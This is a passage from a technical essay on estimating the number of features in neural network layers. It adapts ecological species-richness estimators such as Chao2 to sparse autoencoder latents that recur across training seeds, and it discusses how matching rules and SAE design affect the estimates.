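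The SAE's training is a more likely cause. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) found the same pattern in published SAEs. A version of Zipf's law fitted ranks 100 to 20,000 almost perfectly, but latents beyond rank 20,000 fired less often than the law predicted. Ayonrinde suggests that these latents are undertrained. A latent that rarely fires receives few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less and may eventually die.

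Ayonrinde then designed an SAE in which the researcher sets how many tokens each latent fires on, according to Zipf's law. None of its latents die. Researchers can therefore partly choose the distribution of firing frequencies, and a perfect power law in such an SAE would be no evidence about the network.

One test is to train larger dictionaries on the same layer. As the dictionary grows, the drop should stay at the same frequency and rank if the network runs out of rare features, but move with the last ranks if the dictionary causes it. Peter and Søgaard saw a drop at all three sizes, which fits the dictionary explanation somewhat better, but they also allowed more latents to be active in the larger SAEs, so dictionary size was not the only difference between them.

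Even the middle of the ranking may not match the features. If training assigns many latents to one common feature, as the allocation model allows, each latent fires less often than the feature does.

### Why the data alone give no upper bound

However well a curve fits, a network could still have any number of other features that are too rare to notice. Efron and Thisted illustrate this by imagining that Shakespeare knew a million more words, each expected to appear 10⁻⁶ times in his known works. On average only one of them would appear there, so the counts would hardly change.

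The same argument works for any number of features and any amount of data. If N features are added to the network and each fires on one token in 10N billion, then together they are expected to fire 0.1 times in a sample of a billion tokens, however large N is. There is about a 90% chance that none of them fires, which would leave the data unchanged. Making the features rarer brings this chance as close to 100% as desired.

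No statistical method can reliably compute a finite upper limit on the number of features from the data alone. Suppose a formula calculates an upper limit that must be right at least 95% of the time for every possible network. Whenever it gives a finite limit, some other network with more features than that would almost certainly have produced the same data, and the limit would be wrong for that network. To be right often enough, the formula would have to return infinity at least 95% of the time.

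The share of occurrences that belongs to unseen features does not have this problem. In the example, the N extra features together fire once in 10 billion tokens, however large N is. Lee and Böhme show that, for independent records, the expected missing share depends almost entirely on the counts of species already seen. The only part those counts don't determine is the sum of pᵢⁿ⁺¹ over all species, where pᵢ is the share of species i and n is the sample size. This sum shrinks exponentially as n grows, and very rare species contribute almost nothing to it.

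Any upper bound on the number therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statistical work on estimating totals usually assumes a known minimum frequency. If every species makes up at least one individual in a million, there can't be more than a million species.

### A bound for features above a stated frequency

For features the calculation is slightly different, because many can be active on the same token. As with latents, the firing frequencies of all features add up to the average number active per token, k. Each feature with a frequency of at least p contributes at least p to this sum, so the number of such features, N(p), cannot exceed k divided by p:

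N(p) ≤ k/p.

If an average of k = 100 features are active per token, at most 100 million features can each fire on at least one token in a million (p = 10⁻⁶). Lowering p to one in a billion raises the limit to 100 billion. This bound does not require features to be independent, to have frequencies that follow Zipf's law, or to point in any particular direction. It applies to the corpus on which k and p are measured, and it does not limit the number of features that fire less often than p.

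The limit is reached only if every feature has exactly the frequency p, so the true number is probably much lower. If frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.1 and added up to 100, about 2.6 million features would have frequencies above one in a million, compared with the limit of 100 million. Infinitely many rarer features would make up about a quarter of all firings.

We can also use the bound to check other people's estimates of the total. If a model has a billion features at one layer, as Amodei's figure might suggest, and 100 are active on each token, the average feature fires once in 10 million tokens, which is rare but possible.

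The weak point of this upper bound is k, which has to be the number of features active in the network rather than the number of latents an SAE's design allows to fire. Some of the variance that the Sonnet dictionaries left unexplained may come from active features they missed. If 1,000 features are active on an average token, the upper bound on the number of features that fire on more than one in a million tokens rises from 100 million to a billion.

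## Using repeated training runs as samples

The richness estimators need several samples in which the features that appear depend on chance. For an SAE, a sample could be a token, a body of text or a whole training run, and each choice gives an estimate of a different total.

### Tokens, corpora and seeds

Tokens are the easiest samples to collect, but running them through one trained SAE can only show how many of its latents ever fire, which can't exceed the dictionary size. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a million tokens activated 99.3% of one dictionary's latents at least once, even though three quarters of the latents fired at less than a tenth of the average rate. A discovery curve over those tokens would have levelled off at the dictionary size however many features the network had.

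Training a separate SAE on each of several corpora avoids this limit, because each dictionary can contain latents that the others lack. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, did this with five sets of text and two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of them. From these overlaps, the Lincoln–Petersen formula would give totals from 28,000 to 63,000. The range is wide because the overlap depends on how similar the texts are. An SAE trained on recipes may lack a latent for legal citations because recipes rarely contain them, rather than by chance, so the total depends on which corpora the researcher picked.

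A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the SAE's starting weights. Runs that differ only in their seed differ only by chance, so they are the closest equivalent to repeated surveys of one forest. They can be used to estimate how many distinct latents one training recipe, including the layer, corpus, dictionary size and sparsity, would ever produce. This total can exceed the dictionary size, since every run can add new latents. It can be lower than the number of features in the network because the recipe may never find some of them, or higher because some latents may not represent any feature.

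Chao2 allows the latents within a run to depend on one another, but the runs must be independent, and runs that start from the same weights are not. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly result from the shared seed. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), the apparent stability of another SAE design, the archetypal SAE, was also due to shared starting weights. Chao2 counts such agreement as recapture, which makes the estimated total too low. Most seed studies also feed every run the same text in the same order, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that this probably makes latents easier to match.

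### From training runs to an estimate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train T SAEs on the same layer with the same settings but different seeds, preferably with the text in a different order each time.
2. Remove the dead latents. Their directions may still be close to their random starting values, in which case almost every one would count as a new feature.
3. Compare the latents of different runs and group those that count as the same feature.
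4. Build a presence table, with a row for each feature and a column for each run.
5. Count the features found in exactly one run (Q₁) and exactly two runs (Q₂), and put them into the Chao2 formula.

The next table is an invented example with three runs of an SAE that has four latents.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
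| C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| D | yes | no | no | 1 |
| E | no | yes | no | 1 |
| F | no | no | yes | 1 |
| G | no | no | yes | 1 |

The runs found seven features, with Q₁ = 4 and Q₂ = 1, so the Chao2 estimate is 7 + (2/3) × 4²/2, or about 12. By Turing's method, a further run should contain about Q₁/T = 1.3 new features among its four latents. If Q₂ is zero, the Chao2 formula would divide by zero. *CONSIGN* (2025), which applies Chao's estimator to dividing images into regions, gives the usual solution, which is to replace Q₁²/(2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/(2(Q₂ + 1)).

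Matching latents can take a lot of time and memory. EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo and Belrose, reported in a blog post that finding the best one-to-one pairing between two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory. The time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so pairing two dictionaries as large as the largest one for Sonnet would take about 15,000 years. Matching each latent to its most similar counterpart in the other SAE is much faster, and Paulo and Belrose found that this hardly changes the share of latents with a match.

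### Nine SAEs for one layer of Pythia 160M

Paulo and Belrose's experiment comes closest to the procedure. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the feedforward part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE kept only its k strongest latents on each token. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, in the same order, and varied only the starting weights.

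To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated, so the result probably doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

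They then trained seven more SAEs and matched latents between all 36 pairs. For every combination of two to nine SAEs, they measured the share of each SAE's latents that had no partner in any of the others. The share was 58% with two SAEs and still about 35% with all nine.

Some of the latents without a partner were still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted which texts would activate it. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. A latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, although the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents found in more runs had better scores on average.

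The overlap also fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was lower in the earliest layers and the last layer than in the middle of the model. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep only the k strongest latents. This may be partly why earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of latents in common, though those studies also used smaller dictionaries.

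### Estimates from the published overlaps

Paulo and Belrose did not estimate a total, and a literature search on 6 December 2026 found no published Chao-type estimate for SAE latents. The totals below are new calculations from Paulo and Belrose's rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

With two SAEs, the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives 32,768²/(0.42 × 32,768), or about 78,000.

The nine SAEs already contain more than that. If 35% of each SAE's latents appear in no other SAE, there are about 103,000 singletons. Even if all the remaining latents appeared in all nine SAEs, they would add another 21,000 distinct latents, for a total of at least 124,000. About 35% of the latents in a tenth SAE would also be new, by Turing's method.

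Chao2 also requires the number of doubletons, the features that appear in exactly two runs, which Paulo and Belrose do not report. Across all possible doubleton counts, the estimate is at least about 246,000, but it could be far higher. For example, suppose the layer has 33,000 features that each have a 65% chance of appearing in a run, and the rest of every dictionary consists of latents that never recur. This would reproduce both the 42% and the 35%, but there would be only about 320 doubletons, and the Chao2 estimate would be about 14 million. Paulo and Belrose have released their SAEs and code, so anyone could count the doubletons without training anything.

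EleutherAI's blog post has enough information for a full calculation, though with only three runs. Its set-up appears to be the same as the paper's, but the first two SAEs shared 53% of their latents, and it is unclear why the paper's figure is lower. In the first SAE, 35% of latents had no match in either of the other two. If all three SAEs overlap equally, 41% of each one's latents appear in all three runs and 24% in exactly two. This gives about 34,400 singletons and 11,800 doubletons.

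| Data | Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post, two runs | Lincoln–Petersen | 62,000 |
| Blog post, three runs | Chao2 | 93,000 |
| Paper, two runs | Lincoln–Petersen | 78,000 |
| Paper, nine runs | First-order jackknife | at least 216,000 |
| Paper, nine runs | Chao2 | at least 246,000 |

In both cases the estimate rises as runs are added. An ecologist with results like these would conclude that the survey was still much too small to estimate the total number of species.

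### Whether the count ever stops

The number of distinct latents may not level off with more runs. Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to the share of latents without a partner and found that a power law with an offset fitted significantly better than one without. The offset is a constant that the share approaches but never falls below. If it were 30%, for example, every new run would add at least 9,800 distinct latents. A hundred runs would contain nearly a million, and the count would keep growing in proportion to the number of runs.

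The count would probably keep growing even without the offset. For the total to be finite, the share of new latents has to fall faster than one divided by the number of runs. It fell from 58% with two SAEs to 35% with nine, which is much slower. A plain power law through these two points implies that ten times as many runs would find about 4.6 times as many distinct latents, and that the total would again have no limit. Nine runs are too few to rule out a faster fall with more runs.

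The number of distinct latents has an upper limit, because only finitely many directions can all have similarities below 0.7 to one another. For a 768-dimensional layer like Pythia 160M's, that limit has more than a hundred digits. With an offset of 30%, the number of distinct latents would exceed the model's 160 million parameters after about 16,000 runs. A network this small is unlikely to have learned that many separate features, so at least some of the latents that never recur probably come from the SAE's training.

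### Unequal chances of being found

If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in a run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) of the first SAE's latents would have no partner in any of eight further SAEs. The actual figure is 35%, which means that some latents are very likely to recur and others hardly ever do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with 96 runs on GPT-2.

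These unequal chances explain why the nine runs overtook the Lincoln–Petersen estimate so easily. They can also leave Chao2's lower bound far too low.

Firing frequency only partly explains why runs are more likely to find some features than others. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine runs, but many latents with no match in another run also fired more often than the average latent found in all nine. Counting only features above a certain firing frequency would therefore not make them equally likely to be found.

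*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* looked for better predictors of recurrence, using three SAEs for the even smaller Pythia 70M. It compared latents that had a match in both other runs with latents that had none. Given one of each, firing frequency identified the recurring latent 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbour crowding, a latent's average similarity to the ten nearest latents in its own SAE, was right 82% of the time, and six measures combined were right 87% of the time. The researchers had expected latents in crowded regions to recur less, but they recurred more. The researchers suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover.

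Statisticians who estimate animal populations sometimes use measured traits, such as body size, to model each animal's chance of capture. Crowding could be used the same way for latents. Such a model counts each captured animal as 1/p animals, where p is its chance of being caught at least once. A latent with a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one run has about a 0.9% chance of appearing in at least one of nine, so it would count as about 110 features. If its true chance per run were half that, it would count as over 220. Since a third of all latents apparently have chances this low, the total would depend almost entirely on probabilities too small to measure with nine runs.

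### How the training recipe changes the estimate

Latents recur across runs much more often when SAEs are trained on more data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* saved copies of each SAE during training. Among latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. It uses Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The last column divides one by the fraction of latents that are shared, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total as a multiple of the dictionary size.

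| SAE design | Training tokens | Shared with the 500-million-token SAE | Total, relative to dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 2.2% | 45 times |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 16.9% | 5.9 times |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 28.9% | 3.5 times |
| ReLU | 5 million | 28.4% | 3.5 times |
| ReLU | 25 million | 41.1% | 2.4 times |
| ReLU | 50 million | 47.3% | 2.1 times |

ReLU SAEs are the standard design and use a sparsity penalty, while BatchTopK SAEs limit the average number of active latents. The multiples only illustrate the effect, because a briefly trained SAE and a fully trained one are not equivalent samples. The SAEs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

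An SAE can reconstruct well and still have a low recapture rate. The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but most of their latents had no close match in the 500-million-token SAE. A researcher who stopped training once the reconstruction error levelled off would get far too many singletons. Longer training reduces this problem but may not remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

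Sparsity can matter just as much. When the limit on active latents per token rose from 64 to 256, the share of Pythia 70M latents that matched in both other runs dropped to 3%. Many latents at the higher limit rarely fired, but even among latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, only 16% matched in both other runs.

The most extreme case is in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which added a small penalty on large weights to the training of SAEs for Pythia 70M. Without the penalty, two SAEs shared less than 2% of their 16,384 latents, which would imply a total of over 800,000 features. With it, two SAEs for the same layer shared about 35%, but in the sparsest setting only 1,699 latents stayed alive, and the implied total is about 4,900. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly sets a suitable dictionary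 size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

The share of latents that recur also depends on the network, even when the test of recurrence is the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 latents from five SAEs in each of three settings, which included layers of two image models. The shares that carried over to all four other seeds were 8%, 33% and 58%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report how well their SAEs agree between runs. An average agreement score would not be enough to estimate totals, because the formulas use the counts of singletons and doubletons.

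### Features that no run finds

High overlap between runs would not make the estimate right either. If training always found the best possible dictionary, every run in the simplest version of the allocation model would contain the same N features. There would be no singletons, and every estimator would give a total of N. The differences between seeds that make an estimate possible come from imperfect training.

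Peng and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumption that activations are sums of a few active features, a sufficiently well-trained SAE with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The guarantee does not extend to rarer features. SAEs trained from different seeds should therefore agree on the common features and differ mainly on those whose frequency ranks near m.

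Peng and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing SAEs of different sizes. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, and more common latents were more likely to persist.

Small dictionaries can therefore agree closely and still give an estimate that is far too low. If two SAEs with 512 latents shared 90% of them, for example, the Lincoln–Petersen total would be about 570. But for the same embedding models, the SAEs with 4,096 latents each have about 2,900 that recur in every larger dictionary. If small dictionaries leave out the same features every time, those features never appear in the presence table.

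A larger dictionary would eventually recover features that were missed only because they are rare, but some features may be unrecoverable by any SAE of a given design. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that SAEs fail to recover concepts whose geometry conflicts with the SAE's built-in assumptions, and that a new design could recover some of these concepts. Training the old design with more seeds would not have revealed them.

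Reconstruction error can suggest that an SAE is missing features, but not how many. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* separates this error into a part that is a linear function of the activation and a nonlinear remainder. A more thorough search for the best latent strengths reduced the remainder only slightly. The paper's evidence suggests that the remainder contains fewer ordinary features that still lack a latent than the linear part does. The remainder could contain features that don't correspond to single directions, or it could be error that the SAE itself introduces, which would not represent missing features.

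## Deciding when two latents are the same feature

A researcher filling in the presence table for Chao2 has to decide which latents from different runs belong in the same row. The usual method is to compare their directions, which takes little compute and works well for latents that recur almost exactly. Latents without a close match are harder to place, and the estimate depends on them most.

### Matching by direction

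The simplest rule is to match each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other with the highest cosine similarity, and to accept the match if the similarity is at least 0.7. This can give several latents the same partner. The one-to-one assignment that Paulo and Belrose used avoids this, but it still needs a threshold because it also pairs latents that have nothing similar in the other SAE. Agreement between the encoder and decoder pairings cannot replace the threshold because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, a latent can have the same partner in both pairings even when the two latents are only moderately similar.

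Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that the choice between these two rules hardly matters, since 98% of the latents that had a match under at least one rule had a match under both. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares matching by direction with matching by activity, meaning how strongly each latent fires on 50,000 images. Both gave the same ranking of methods for finding features. But rules that give the same ranking can still find different numbers of matches, and the estimated total number of features depends on how many matches are found.

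The threshold of 0.7 is largely a convention. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far closer than chance. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* rotated one dictionary at random and found that none of its latents reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 with any latent in the other. Still, 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, because at that similarity only about half of one vector's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

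Matches at this threshold also aren't always transitive. Suppose latents A, B and C come from three runs and lie in one plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. A and B have a similarity of 0.77, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.17. To guarantee that A and C reach 0.7, the other two similarities would have to be at least 0.92. One-to-one assignment doesn't solve this, because the algorithm matches each pair of runs separately. Following the matches from run 1 to run 2 to run 3 can lead to a different latent than going from run 1 to run 3 directly.

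A presence table needs a grouping rule as well as a matching rule, because latent A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. If a chain of matches is enough, all three are one feature, but if every pair in a group must match, they are at least two. To pool latents from several runs, Gerasimov and colleagues use the same filter as Bussmann and Leask, which keeps a latent only if its similarity to every latent already kept is below 0.7. The filter keeps A and C if it starts with A, but only B if it starts with B.

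### What wrong matches do to the estimate

In the invented example with three runs, feature C appeared in runs 1 and 2. If its two latents fail to match, C is counted as two features that each appear once. The number of features found rises from 7 to 8, singletons rise from 4 to 6, and doubletons fall from 1 to 0. The Chao2 estimate rises from about 12 to 18, with the second figure calculated using the alternative formula for zero doubletons.

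Such errors add up quickly. Suppose ten runs contain 1,000 distinct features, including 200 singletons and 100 doubletons.

| Matching errors | Features found | Singletons | Doubletons | Chao2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,180 |
| 20 doubletons split | 1,020 | 240 | 80 | 1,344 |
| 50 doubletons split | 1,050 | 300 | 50 | 1,860 |
| 20 pairs of singletons wrongly merged | 980 | 160 | 120 | 1,076 |

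Splitting 50 doubletons adds 50 features to the list but 680 to the estimate. Each split raises the number of singletons, which the formula squares, and lowers the number of doubletons, which it divides by. Wrong merges have the opposite effect, but it is smaller in this example.

Microbiologists have the same problem on a larger scale. They identify microbes by reading DNA, and a reading error can make a known microbe look like a new one. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, give the example of viral DNA from pig faeces, in which 9,988 sequences seemed to belong to 8,833 types. There were 8,025 singletons and 605 doubletons, so the Chao1 estimate was 62,057 types.

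They corrected the figure by discarding the singleton count and estimating it from the types seen two, three and four times, which reading errors affect much less. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives Chao1 its lower bound on unseen species, also gives a lower bound on singletons of about 2f₂²/(3f₃). Chiu and Chao add a term to reduce the remaining bias:

f₁ ≈ 2f₂²/(3f₃) + 2f₂ (f₂/(3f₃) − f₃/(4f₄)).

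With f₂ = 605, f₃ = 129 and f₄ = 41, this predicts 2,831 singletons instead of 8,025, and the estimated total falls to 10,261. Two other methods gave 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample.

Some software removes singletons before anyone calculates an estimate. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, DADA2 discards them and Deblur keeps them. Without singletons, Chao1's estimate of the number missing is always zero. Chiu and Chao's correction is less drastic, and *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* applies it to insect DNA by removing the surplus singletons at random. Their original formula sometimes gave negative numbers when data were sparse, so the paper had to adjust it.

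The correction would be harder to justify for SAEs. It assumes that errors create only singletons, but a missed match can also split a feature found in six runs into two features found in three runs each. Chiu and Chao's simulations suggest a simpler check, which is whether the number of singletons keeps rising as the sample grows. In the simulations it kept rising when there were errors, but eventually fell when there were none. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment it rose from about 38,000 with two SAEs to about 103,000 with nine. Matching errors could explain this, but the number of singletons also rises early in a survey without errors.

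*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of a match can change the result. The researchers wanted to know how many different instructions could improve a prompt for a given task. They collected 180 short instructions per task, such as a request to avoid filler words, and used Chao1 to estimate how many they had missed. Two instructions counted as the same if they shared enough words.

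When two instructions counted as the same only if their shared words made up at least half of all the words in both, nearly every instruction was new and the list seemed to have no end. If all 180 instructions were singletons, the formula would give a total of 16,290. When a quarter was enough, the same data gave estimates of about 191 instructions for one task and 550 for another. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the list seems finite depends on how finely one distinguishes its items, not on the task. The estimates were still very uncertain under the looser rule. For a third task the estimate was 337, but leaving out one of the three sampling runs moved it as low as 159 or as high as 498.

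### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer of GPT-2

The most detailed evidence on which latents recur comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which only the 64 strongest could be active on each token. The SAEs saw the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. The share with a match estimates the latent's reappearance probability, the chance that another run would also find it.

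The average probability was about 75%, but relatively few latents were near the middle of the range. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and the stable ones on 0.44%. The two groups also tended to respond to different things. A language model described each latent, and its descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Its descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 11% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone.

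Removing unstable latents had little effect. These latents fire less often than stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions still worsened much less than when stable latents were removed. The researchers also built new SAEs from the least reproducible latents of earlier runs. After a little further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations worse than SAEs that started from random weights and had the same amount of training.

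Unstable latents may still be useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from the most reproducible latents and trained them further, some latents moved towards directions that fewer runs share. Those directions apparently helped with reconstruction.

Unstable latents could easily make up most of the estimated total number of features. Each run has about 1,600 of them, so the 96 runs contain about 154,000. Each matches latents in at most four other runs, so even with consistent grouping they would count as at least 31,000 distinct features. A single run has only about 8,600 stable latents.

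### Different axes for the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same part of the activation space. For example, one person might describe positions on a flat map by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and north-west. Their axes differ, but both pairs describe the same map, and a third pair would cover nothing new.

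In GPT-2, sets of unstable latents effectively used 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Equally large sets of stable latents used about 80%. The main dimensions used by unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs well. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE did almost as well on another. But 450 dimensions is more than half of the layer, so we should expect some overlap between runs.

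One test of whether shared regions can cause instability used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing and resembled the true features less closely, though the region they covered was similar between runs.

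The 20 features were real, but the SAEs failed to recover them as individual directions. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the contributions of the well-recovered latents from the activations and sorting what remained into 20 groups. The method requires knowing in advance that there are 20, so it can't be used to count features in a real network.

If the same thing happens in language models, many singletons are different axes for one region rather than new features. More data may not fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if several conditions hold, including that all the best solutions contain the same directions. That condition fails when several sets of axes fit the data equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues say their experiments show a possible cause of instability and don't prove that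 every unstable latent arises this way.

In SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. Recurrence in the real GPT-2 therefore depends on what the model learned and not just on the SAE or the text. Automatic descriptions of latents from the random network could still score highly, and the number of distinct latents across runs could be enormous for such a network.

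### How much the SAE design matters

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with other SAE designs on the same layer, keeping the dictionary size at 16,384.

| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Standard sparsity penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
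| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents per token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several such limits, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK.

The standard design is the most stable, but it explains less variance for a given number of active latents. Poorer reconstruction isn't the whole reason for its stability, because the standard SAE with 91 active latents explains about the same variance as the TopK SAE with 32, yet the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable latents. An estimate based on TopK runs would therefore include many more singletons for the same network.

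The unstable share also depends on the network and layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. A larger dictionary can raise or lower it. Increasing the dictionary to 65,536 latents reduced the share at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 9%, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

### Crowded and isolated latents

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that isolated latents were less stable than those in crowded regions, where many latents have similar directions. One might expect the opposite if unstable latents are interchangeable axes.

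Some of this could be a flaw in the matching rule, because a latent in a crowded region may reach a similarity of 0.7 with a neighbour of its true counterpart. To check, the researchers compared when matched latents fire. The typical correlation between a latent's activity and its match's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-most-similar latent. The correlation between matches was higher in the most crowded regions (0.95) than in the most isolated (0.87), so matches in crowded regions seem to be genuine.

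These results concern latents that recur, while Gerasimov and colleagues were trying to explain those that don't, so the results don't refute the explanation based on shared regions. Unstable latents can share a region of several hundred dimensions and still be far apart within it. But the results do make it less likely that the stable latents are arbitrary axes that happen to match.

### Matching by effect

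Two latents with the same decoder direction can still do different things, because the direction determines what a latent adds but not when it fires. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests for this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It subtracts a latent's contribution from the activations, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in the output. It then repeats this, removing the latent's partner from another SAE instead. The pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

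The next table shows results for 2,560 one-to-one pairs in each of three settings. Directions match if the encoder and decoder similarities both exceed 0.7. The last two columns are new calculations that apply the Lincoln–Petersen formula to each share.

| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Directions match | Same effect | Total by direction | Total by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 31,000 | 52,000 |
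| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 11,800 | 14,900 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 3,900 | 4,400 |

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with matching directions failed the test. No pair without matching directions passed, and neither did any pair the researcher matched at random. The researcher also copied each SAE and swapped the encoder weights between latents, so every copied latent had exactly the same direction as its original but fired on different tokens. None of these 640 pairs passed.

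A formula from the same work explains why a similarity of 0.7 is often too low. At the layer where the latents act, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how well the latents' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)². To keep it at or below 25%, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair with c = 0.7 has an error of at least 51%, even if both latents always fire together. When the researcher looked for the similarities that best predicted the outcome of the full test, the result was 0.96 for decoder directions and 0.71 for encoder weights.

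The image models also provide some evidence that unmatched latents don't simply describe the same space along different axes. If they did, a combination of latents from the other SAE should often reproduce an unmatched latent's effect. To test this, the researcher fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE to each latent's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs whose directions didn't match, and at most 11 of them passed this test. However, a latent fires only above a certain level, so two SAEs could cover the same region even if no fixed weighted sum of one's latents reproduces the other's.

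### One feature covered by many latents

Feature manifolds create another kind of mismatch, because an SAE can cover the same curve or surface in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between runs. For example, one SAE might have a latent for the start of the week and another for the end, while an SAE from a second run divides the week at different points. The two SAEs may have no matching latents even though both cover the days of the week.

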